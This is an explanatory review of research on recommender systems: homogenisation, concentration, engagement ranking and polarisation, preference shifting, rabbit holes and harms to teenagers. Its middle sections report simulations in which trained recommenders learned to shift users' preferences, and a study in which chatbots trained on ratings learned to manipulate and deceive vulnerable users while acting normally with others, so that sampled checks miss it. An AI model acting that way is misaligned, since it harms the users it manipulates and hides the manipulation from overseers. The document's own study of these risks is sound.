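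Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 people with fixed tastes to study whether people's choices become more alike. At each step, each person chose one item based on their own preferences and the order of a list. The researchers compared several types of recommender, including matrix factorisation and ranking by popularity, with an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences.

When trained only once, the recommenders made people's choices slightly more alike than the ideal system did, but the effect soon faded. When retrained at every step, they kept making choices more alike, without a matching gain in how much people valued what they chose. The people who benefited least usually made choices especially similar to someone else's. Ranking by popularity made the whole population's choices most alike. Matrix factorisation and a method based on items' attributes made similar people's choices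 about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated attention on fewer items.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also used simulations to study variety within one person's choices. When the feedback loop ran with people following recommendations at a constant rate, individual variety fell over time for every recommender and dataset tested. Changing that rate mainly affected how varied people's choices were at the start, and variety still declined.

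Netflix has measured concentration across everyone on its live service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. None of the changes targeted popular or unpopular titles.

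The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which squares each title's share of the total and adds the results. The index is 0.25 if four titles each have 25% of plays, and 0.52 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Among subscribers with the improved recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%.

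To explain this, Aridor and colleagues use a model in which the recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little evidence to identify a better match. Suppose Maya would most enjoy a moderately popular crime drama. An older system can't identify that match with confidence, so it recommends a hit that she ignores. A better system can find the drama with the same amount of data. Hits gain little because they already reach the people who like them best. The least popular titles also gain little, because the system has few viewers to learn from and few people would like those titles best.

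All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomized, so the result is strong evidence about that service. It is compatible with the simulations because Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders with an ideal, whereas Netflix compared a newer version with an older one. Better recommendations could spread viewing out and still leave it more concentrated than ideal ones would. The experiment also didn't switch off the feedback loop, since Netflix's recommenders learn from viewing that earlier recommendations influenced. It doesn't show whether each person's viewing became more varied, either. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, but the additional titles may have been similar to those they already watched.

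Other live experiments compare personalised recommendations with ones that are the same for everyone. Aridor and colleagues cite a Spotify podcast experiment, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), as evidence that personalisation can increase engagement and spread total consumption over more items. However, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that experiments usually cover short periods, and that even large ones have reached opposite conclusions about how recommenders affect behaviour. The live evidence gives good reason to doubt that better recommenders always favour popular items, but it can't rule out the slower narrowing found in simulations.

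### When the most active people have the most extreme views

Popularity can also be misleading because some people like and share much more than others. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how this affects news. In the model, each news item gives an estimate of some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Both the items and people's opinions are spread around the truth in a bell curve, so most are fairly close to it.

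The model makes three main assumptions about people:

- They are more likely to click on items near the top of the ranking.
- Most prefer items on their own side of the issue.
- After clicking, they like or share an item only if it is close to their own view, and people with more extreme views are more likely to do so.

The platform ranks items by popularity, giving each click 1 point and each like or share η points. Let h be the average number of likes or shares per click before the ranking affects anyone's choices. Then:

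expected popularity per click = 1 + η × h

Suppose h is 0.02 for a moderate item and 0.08 for an extreme one. If likes and shares don't count (η = 0), both items score 1. If η is 100, the moderate item scores 3 and the extreme one scores 9. The extreme item moves up the ranking, so more people click on it, including people who would never share it.

In the researchers' simulations, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, measured from the difference between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that cares only about engagement would choose a high weight. Personalised rankings increased polarisation further but had little effect on misinformation.

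The result depends on who shares. If people with moderate and extreme views are equally likely to share, a higher weight has the opposite effect, because most people are near the truth and promote items near it too. Germano and colleagues defend their assumption with data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, whose shares of political news came disproportionately from the two extremes. Shares of sport and entertainment news didn't show this pattern.

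A more questionable assumption is that the truth lies in the middle of people's opinions, which makes extreme items inaccurate by definition. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a related model, in which some settings came from experiments with people.

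Germano and colleagues also compared surveys from before and after Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change in 2018. In Italy, the share of people with non-moderate political views rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. In the United States, it rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. These results fit the model, but people chose whether to use Facebook, and the Italian survey didn't measure Facebook use. Something else may have affected the groups differently in the same period.

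### How producers change what there is to recommend

In Germano's model, the supply of news is fixed and only people's attention shifts. On a real platform, authors can also change what they make. If the ranking gives replies a high weight, authors have a reason to write more posts that provoke replies. The system then learns from a different set of posts, and people who would have preferred something else can't show that through their clicks if nobody has written it.

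In one example from a live platform, the Polish party reported posting more negative material after Facebook's 2018 change. Producers may also respond to a recommender that finds audiences more accurately. Aridor and colleagues cite research showing that studios have been able to keep making medium-budget films in the streaming era. This is consistent with their finding that moderately popular titles gain most from better recommendations, but it doesn't show that recommenders were the cause.

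Producers' choices can also make readers' preferences look different from what they are. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, modelled a publisher that wants people to engage with false stories and readers who prefer true ones. A successful strategy is to publish mostly true stories when interest is low, then switch to more false ones once readers are engaged. Here is an example with invented numbers:

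| | Share of stories readers engage with | True stories | False stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-interest weeks | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| High-interest weeks | 60% | 20 | 80 |

In the model, readers who don't check stories closely are equally likely to engage with true and false ones within each week. Over the whole period, however, they engage with 52% of the false stories and only 28% of the true ones. A ranking algorithm trained on the totals would learn to promote the publisher's false stories. Readers who pay enough attention engage more with true stories than false ones.

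A publisher that only wants engagement can make the same mistake. If it assumes that readers like false stories, it publishes more of them whenever engagement rises. The false stories then appear more popular, which seems to confirm the assumption.

Stewart and colleagues compared the model with Facebook engagement for 1,000 articles from 40 outlets. A group of 1,000 Americans had rated the headlines for accuracy. On mainstream sites, articles that seemed more accurate got slightly more engagement (an average correlation of 0.13). On misinformation sites, such articles got slightly less (−0.11). The researchers also surveyed 511 members of the public and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. Both groups said they would rather click on and share accurate headlines, and this held when fact-checkers judged the accuracy.

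People may claim to care about accuracy more than they do, so the surveys don't settle what they want. The Facebook data are also a snapshot, so they don't show whether publishers changed their mix of stories as engagement rose and fell. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out that false stories attract readers for other reasons, such as novelty.

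## Could a recommender learn to change its users' preferences?

What people are shown can change what they want, which is called a preference shift. Many models of the feedback loop assume instead that people's tastes stay fixed while the data about them become misleading. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system rewarded for long-run engagement could raise its score by shifting people's preferences in ways that make them easier to engage.

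Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a strong version of this argument on a World Economic Forum podcast. He argued that a system can get more clicks by sending a series of items that makes someone "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes next than by sending people what they already like. The software could do this without understanding people, as long as it had a record of what each person saw and clicked on, and a training method that favours whatever leads to the most clicks in the long run.

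### Why planning ahead could pay

Suppose a system makes three recommendations to Maya. She has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a moderate item and only a 0.4 chance of clicking on a provoking one. But seeing a provoking item makes her more interested in similar items, and she then has a 0.8 chance of clicking on those.

| | First item | Second item | Third item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
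| Moderate items only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Provoking items | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A myopic system, which optimizes for only the next click, starts with the moderate item because 0.5 is more than 0.4, while a system that plans for all three clicks starts with the provoking one. The provoking items still score higher, 0.71 to 0.70, even if a click one step later counts for only 30% of a click now and a click two steps later for 9%.

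Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a system to plan like this. Designers specify the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, how actions change the state, and the reward for each result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, include the person's preferences, θ, among the things that actions can change. For three recommendations, the total is:

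total reward = R(item 1, θ₁) + R(item 2, θ₂) + R(item 3, θ₃)

Here θ₂ depends partly on item 1, and θ₃ on items 1 and 2. The system can therefore raise the total by choosing items that suit the person's current preferences or by changing those preferences. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. After three such recommendations, the total is +100.

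Planning further ahead can also remove a reason to influence people. Suppose Maya has a 0.6 chance of clicking a misleading headline, but then trusts the feed less and has only a 0.3 chance of clicking each later item. The expected total is 1.2 clicks, compared with 1.5 for moderate items, so the planner would avoid the headline that the myopic system would choose. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

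### What happened in simulations

The main experiments on this question used simulated users, whose preferences researchers can observe and safely change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a system to make 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers programmed the simulation so that seeing articles from the opposing side gradually made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum of 75%.

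The system learned to exploit this rule. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles until about halfway through, and mostly left-wing ones after that. For the user described above, each right-wing article reduced expected clicks by 0.3, but together they could raise expected clicks by as much as 0.35 for each of the 15 recommendations in the second half. The system did the reverse with right-wing users and used no such strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change in a way that increased clicks.

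Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations didn't change users' preferences. This definition doesn't require an intention to manipulate. In their simulation, training led to a tampering strategy each time they repeated it, even though a simple alternative got about as much reward. The alternative recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with the most successful source.

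In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to detect and discourage such behaviour. They compared myopic and planning recommenders, then trained another planner with a penalty for shifting people's preferences too far. They measured the shift by estimating how much people would have valued the same items if their preferences had stayed the same or had developed under random recommendations.

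| | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement 31% above the myopic system's, but it did so by choosing items that people would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%. A company would notice a loss that large, although it left engagement only 8% below the myopic system's. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction as the planner, but less strongly.

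A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly. However, it underestimated the problem with the unpenalised planner, the system that most needed correcting, giving it a combined score of 8.91 on the three measures when the true figure was 6.33.

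Both simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way to change preferences, if one exists. They can't show how often one exists on real platforms, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which planning would lead to manipulation.

### Systems that don't plan

Many deployed rankers don't plan for the long run. X's model, for example, predicts how a viewer will respond to each post. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for recommendation, says that moving an existing industrial system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily involve planning far ahead, either. Kuaishou used it to train OneRec, but the main reward came from predicted responses to the recommended videos.

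A system trained only for immediate reward can still end up changing preferences if its developers select models by their long-run results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, the software could take an extra half point, but it would then lose a full point in the next round. It was trained to maximize only the current round's score, so it should always have taken the half point, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

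They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that happened to give up the half point did better over several rounds, so they survived and spread. With large populations, the software often learned to give up points now for more later, although no individual copy had been trained to plan.

The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, seeing an article always increased a person's interest in its topic, and people used the service more when it matched their interests better. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, which can improve accuracy without changing anyone's interests if unpredictable people leave. The extra shift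 appeared only in models that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that less accurate models couldn't take advantage of such shifts.

A company that uses A/B tests to choose between rankers is also selecting by results. In the example with Maya, suppose one version of a myopic ranker happens to overrate provoking items. It would lose a test that counted only the first click, by 0.4 to 0.5, but win a test that counted all three, by 2.0 to 1.5. Longer tests can reveal that people are tired of clickbait, but they can also favor a version that has made people easier to engage. You can't tell from retention alone whether a user is happier with the service or has preferences that have changed to suit it.

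Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Companies are also building long-term results into training. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest does this without full reinforcement learning, which they say remains difficult to deploy. They looked for behaviour that predicted when people would go from being active at most one day a week to at least three. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs, while skimming many topics was a bad sign after adjusting for how much each person had seen.

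Pinterest then gave recommendations credit for what people did later in the same session:

later reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the value of the person's next action, such as saving an image, and γ determines how quickly the credit shrinks. Pinterest also penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. In A/B tests, these rewards increased engagement and retention. Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

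If γ is 1 and clicks are the only reward, this formula would credit the first provoking item in Maya's example with 1.6 later clicks, compared with 1.0 for the moderate one. A system trained to predict that credit could favour the provoking item without planning anything. Pinterest's results don't show that this happened, because its researchers didn't measure whether people's tastes changed. The rewards may have helped people find more of what they were looking for. But Pinterest's system shows that a model can be trained on the long-run effects of its recommendations without reinforcement learning.

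Training chatbots on user ratings can create the same incentive, because a chatbot can earn higher ratings by flattering or misleading people as well as by helping them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who gave high ratings for it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The users were simulated, as in the recommender studies, so the result shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real chatbots manipulate people.

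### Which changes are illegitimate?

All experience changes preferences to some extent, and people often welcome the change. Suppose a music service plays Maya an opera piece that she has a 0.4 chance of finishing. She then develops a taste for opera, and her chance of finishing later pieces rises to 0.8. The numbers are the same as for the provoking items, but few people would call this manipulation. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues points out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics as the conspiracy example can make the influence seem desirable. Engagement data alone therefore can't determine which changes are acceptable.

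One possible standard is the person's initial preferences. This standard would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would keep Maya from discovering opera. If Bob already believed the theories when he started using the system, the standard would favour keeping him a believer. Using his final preferences is worse, because any change would then count as justified if the system made him approve of it afterwards.

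Another option is to compare people's preferences with what they would have been without the recommender. The 2022 simulations approximated this with random recommendations, but a random selection isn't neutral if most of the available items are sensational. A stricter rule, also from the 2024 paper, allows a system only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could end up with. Bob's two sets of preferences conflict so strongly that this rule permits only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

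More recent proposals focus on the size of the change or how it came about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting both the total shift and the shift at any one step, measured against a baseline system. This would prevent rapid changes without freezing people's tastes, but someone has to choose the baseline and the limits, and people may be glad of a large change. *Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on accounts of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and that they can't endorse on reflection. These accounts explain the difference between opera and conspiracy theories better than a limit on size does, but applying them means asking people, because their behaviour doesn't show what they would endorse.

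People can also protect themselves by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who do this and finds that, under some conditions, they prefer it even though they consume less. This protection depends on people noticing the drift, which is difficult if it happens gradually over hundreds of recommendations.

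Companies can act despite these disagreements. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. With the incentive to change preferences removed, people can still change their minds because of good arguments or new evidence. A rough measure of preference shift can also serve as a warning. If a new ranker moves people's tastes much further than the old one did, staff can investigate before launching it, even without a complete theory of legitimate influence.

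### Evidence from live platforms

There is little direct evidence that deployed recommenders have learned to change preferences. On the podcast, Russell called the available data suggestive but not conclusive and said the claim about manipulation came from mathematical models. He also pointed out that social media companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. Field experiments on political opinions test whether feeds change attitudes, but a change in attitudes wouldn't show that the system had learned to cause it.

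The sleep campaign on a Chinese video platform shows how hard it is to identify a preference shift. The platform stopped boosting the celebrity videos for each person once they had received one, and it recommended roughly 400 videos a day to each person. Only 18% of the treatment group received a celebrity video, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Yet eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treatment group.

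Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender discovered existing tastes, because recommendations changed most in categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. Some details fit this view less well. In the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for gaming videos but by only 0.6% for celebrity entertainment. People also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category. Either better choices within each category or a stronger habit of watching at night could explain that, and the platform would record much the same behaviour in both cases.

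A better test could follow the design of Google's long-running experiments, in which people who saw poor adverts learned to ignore later ones. Those experiments are evidence from a live service that what a company shows people can change how they respond months later, although in that case it made them harder to engage. A video platform could give two groups different rankers for several months, then give both the same feed and compare what they chose. Any remaining difference would have to come from the people, not the current recommendations. Asking both groups how they felt about their new habits would help show whether they welcomed the change.

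## Do recommendations lead people to extreme or harmful content and contacts?

A recommender could expose people to harmful material in several ways. It could show them mostly what they already agree with, which the activist Eli Pariser named the filter bubble in a 2011 book. It could gradually lead them to more extreme material, which critics call a rabbit hole. Or it could identify people who are already drawn to harmful material, or vulnerable to it, and show them more. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, someone could live in a filter bubble of mild opinions, and a recommender could show extremist videos to someone who first found them elsewhere.

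### Early audits of YouTube

The idea of a YouTube "rabbit hole" became popular in 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that watching Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations for white supremacist rants, and watching videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a path across 349 channels. It compared mainstream media with the far-right "alt-right" and two milder groups, the "alt-lite" and the "intellectual dark web".

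"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" analyzed more than 72 million comments and found that people who commented on milder channels often moved on to alt-right ones. The comments don't show what caused them to move. The researchers also collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019. They could reach alt-right videos through YouTube's channel recommendations, but not through its video recommendations.

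Other early studies reached different conclusions. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, included seven studies of extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender. But some of the best-known audits used accounts with no viewing history, so they couldn't test what YouTube recommends to people whose past viewing could indicate their politics.

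In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues built watch histories for 100,000 automated accounts by having each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row.

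The homepages favoured videos from each account's own political side. The first recommendation was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing accounts and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. But about 16% of the very left-wing accounts got a right-leaning video first.

Following the suggestions barely made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing ones. But the share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts came across at least one such recommendation. A small chance at each step adds up over many steps. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of producing such a recommendation, about a third of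 accounts would get at least one.

Haroon and colleagues also found signs of a right-wing bias, but Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) found the opposite using six invented political personas in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. The direction of any overall bias may depend on how researchers build their accounts and classify videos.

### What real users watched

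Automated accounts can't show what people choose to watch. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos rose from 0.17% of their YouTube viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, although the number of people who mainly watched these videos didn't grow.

The researchers checked which page people had visited just before each video:

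| Previous page | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Search | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Another website | 41% | 40% | 34% |

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and beside whatever is playing, so recommendations could account for up to about 44% of far-right views, compared with 41% for centrist videos and 51% for left-leaning ones. Far-right videos weren't more common late in a session or in longer sessions, as they would be if YouTube were steadily leading people towards them. The browsing records don't include the recommendations people ignored, so YouTube may have been offering more extreme videos than people accepted.

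*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension from July to December 2020 that saved what they watched on YouTube and what the site recommended beside it. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. A larger group, 15%, watched "alternative" channels, which the researchers defined as channels that try to legitimise discredited views.

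Chen and colleagues then applied an explicit test for a rabbit hole, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Participants who met it at least once |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

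Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. Most viewing of these channels came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type. Many viewers also held related attitudes before the study. The researchers had measured hostile sexism in many of the participants in 2018. They estimated that a person with the highest score would watch 51 minutes of extremist videos a week, compared with a few seconds for a person with the lowest.

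The recommender may still have played some part. A subscription counts as evidence of the person's own choice, but an earlier recommendation may have introduced them to the channel. YouTube had also begun limiting recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, before the study, and said the limits had halved the watch time those videos got from recommendations. Chen and colleagues point out that some susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019. Although 3% is a small share of the sample, the same share of American adults would be several million people.

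### Separating the user from the algorithm

To measure a recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without following its recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, estimated this from the histories of 125 real users, an unusually large number of whom watched far-right videos.

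Four bots first watched the same 60 videos that the real user had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the user's next 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules: take the top suggestion beside the video, take a random one from the side of the page, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

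If the real user's next videos have an average partisan score of 0.20, where 0 is neutral, and the bot's have an average of 0.12, the recommendations are more moderate than the person's own choices. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12, so the auditor would conclude that YouTube promotes partisan videos.

In the experiment, bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, and there was little difference for centrist users. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar suggestions within about 30 videos, but they lingered on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

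The experiment compares following recommendations blindly with choosing among everything available on YouTube. The real users probably accepted some recommendations, so their viewing doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. Years of earlier recommendations may also have influenced their tastes before the experiment began.

### Why bots and people give different answers

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses simulations to explain how a recommender can favour extreme videos without causing many people to watch them. Most people don't want niche material, so they rarely pick it when they have a choice.

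Suppose every list of 20 recommended videos includes one extremist video. A bot that picks one video at random from each of 20 lists has a 64% chance of watching at least one extremist video. If Maya would click on the extremist video in only one of every 1,000 lists, her chance is 2%. A committed fan might click on it every time. The bot's result reflects what the recommender offers, but it greatly overstates Maya's chance of watching an extremist video and understates the fan's. In the simulations, the recommender could also learn from people like Maya and show such videos less.

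### Experiments with slanted recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's views. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real videos and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people.

In three of the experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people got two recommendations from each side, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. The slanted recommendations increased the share of like-minded videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. They rarely had a detectable effect on people's opinions. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one of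 the minimum wage experiments.

The fourth experiment imitated a rabbit hole. It showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. The researchers had to create the increasingly extreme sequence themselves because, in the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

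These are good experiments on how one session affects a typical viewer's opinion of a familiar issue. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. Months of viewing could have a larger effect, and so could a single session on a few susceptible people.

### Accounts posing as teenagers on TikTok and Instagram

Researchers have studied self-harm and eating disorder content mainly by using fake teenage accounts. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds in four countries, then paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. TikTok recommended suicide content to one account within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content to another within eight minutes. Accounts whose usernames suggested a wish to lose weight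 got about 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, tested TikTok and Instagram Reels for *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). Its accounts posed as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. The charity judged 96% of the videos recommended on TikTok and 97% of those on Reels to be harmful.

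Both audits show that a few signals of interest could be enough to fill a young person's feed with this material. They can't show how many teenagers have such feeds, because the researchers chose what the accounts would respond to. A real teenager might skip these videos or watch them along with others about football and music. TikTok made this objection to the 2022 audit and also complained that the researchers had counted videos about recovery along with ones that promote eating disorders. Counting them together makes the totals hard to interpret, although the difference between the two sets of accounts still suggests that TikTok responded to signs of vulnerability.

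In 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study that found a similar pattern in a sample of what real teenagers saw on Instagram. Material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the posts seen by teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, about three times the 3.3% seen by the rest. The study couldn't establish whether the posts made them feel worse or whether they saw more of these posts because of their interests.

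The YouTube results may not apply to feeds like TikTok and Reels. Maya avoids extremist videos on YouTube by not choosing them from a list. In these feeds, the next video starts playing before she can reject it, and the recommender may treat a few seconds of shocked attention as interest.

### When the recommended item is a child

A recommender can also harm someone by showing that person's account to somebody else. Facebook and Instagram suggest accounts to follow or befriend, partly through a feature called People You May Know. In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance in the state. Its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026) cites the company's own documents about this feature. In a June 2019 document, Meta reported that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an internal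 chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections".

A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) that, according to internal documents, Meta recommended children to groomers at "nearly four times" the rate it recommended them to other users. The rate for other users is a necessary baseline because teenagers make up a large part of Instagram's users, so almost any set of recommendations would include some.

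These figures don't measure how many children came to harm. The 26% is a share of the recommendations Meta made to one group of suspicious accounts, not the share of teenagers who were recommended to them. The 80% comes from a staff message, and the court's findings don't show how the employee calculated it. It also covers only the connections that broke Meta's rules, so it doesn't mean that most suggestions were dangerous. Still, if the employee was even roughly right, the recommender was the main way these adults and children connected.

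Ordinary interest prediction can recommend teenagers' accounts to adults who have a sexual interest in them. Teenagers at one school tend to follow each other, so collaborative filtering treats their accounts as similar. If a man follows ten of them, the system predicts that he is likely to follow an eleventh. The prediction doesn't require his age or motive, and a new classmate's record of follows might look similar. In Meta's 2019 tests, people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts, as well as photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in "little girls", KVIA reported.

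Predicting more accurately what the viewer wants would make this problem worse. Asking him about the recommendation would also make it worse, since he might say he was delighted with it. The recommendation harms a child who didn't ask to be recommended to him, so a safe system needs a rule that excludes the child's account before ranking begins.

Fortune (2024) reported that employees had discussed the feature's dangers in 2020 and 2021, and New Mexico accused Meta of responding too slowly. Meta said the state had quoted its documents selectively. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said at the trial that the company had introduced safety features such as Teen Accounts even though they reduced growth and engagement. The court accepted that Meta had made significant improvements during the case, but ordered it to keep teenagers' accounts in the state private by default and never to recommend them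 to adults they aren't connected to.

That rule works only if Meta knows who is a teenager and who is an adult, and people lie about their age. Recommendations also aren't the only route to exploitation. A representative of the state testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, threatening to publish a victim's intimate images. But the court said the most significant source of harm on Meta's platforms was algorithms recommending adults and adolescents to each other. It left WhatsApp out of its order partly because the app doesn't recommend people.

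### Which claim holds, and for whom

YouTube has a weak filter bubble. People with strong political views get homepages that favour their side, but they still see some videos from the other. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* and other simulation studies predict that each person's choices will narrow over time, but nobody has tracked real YouTube users and their recommendations for long enough to check.

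The idea that recommendations gradually lead viewers to more extreme videos is a poor explanation of how most people reach extremist content on YouTube, at least since 2019. The evidence for earlier years is thinner. Browsing records from that period show no drift towards the far right within sessions, but they don't include the recommendations users saw. Researchers haven't run comparable tests on TikTok or Instagram with real users' histories.

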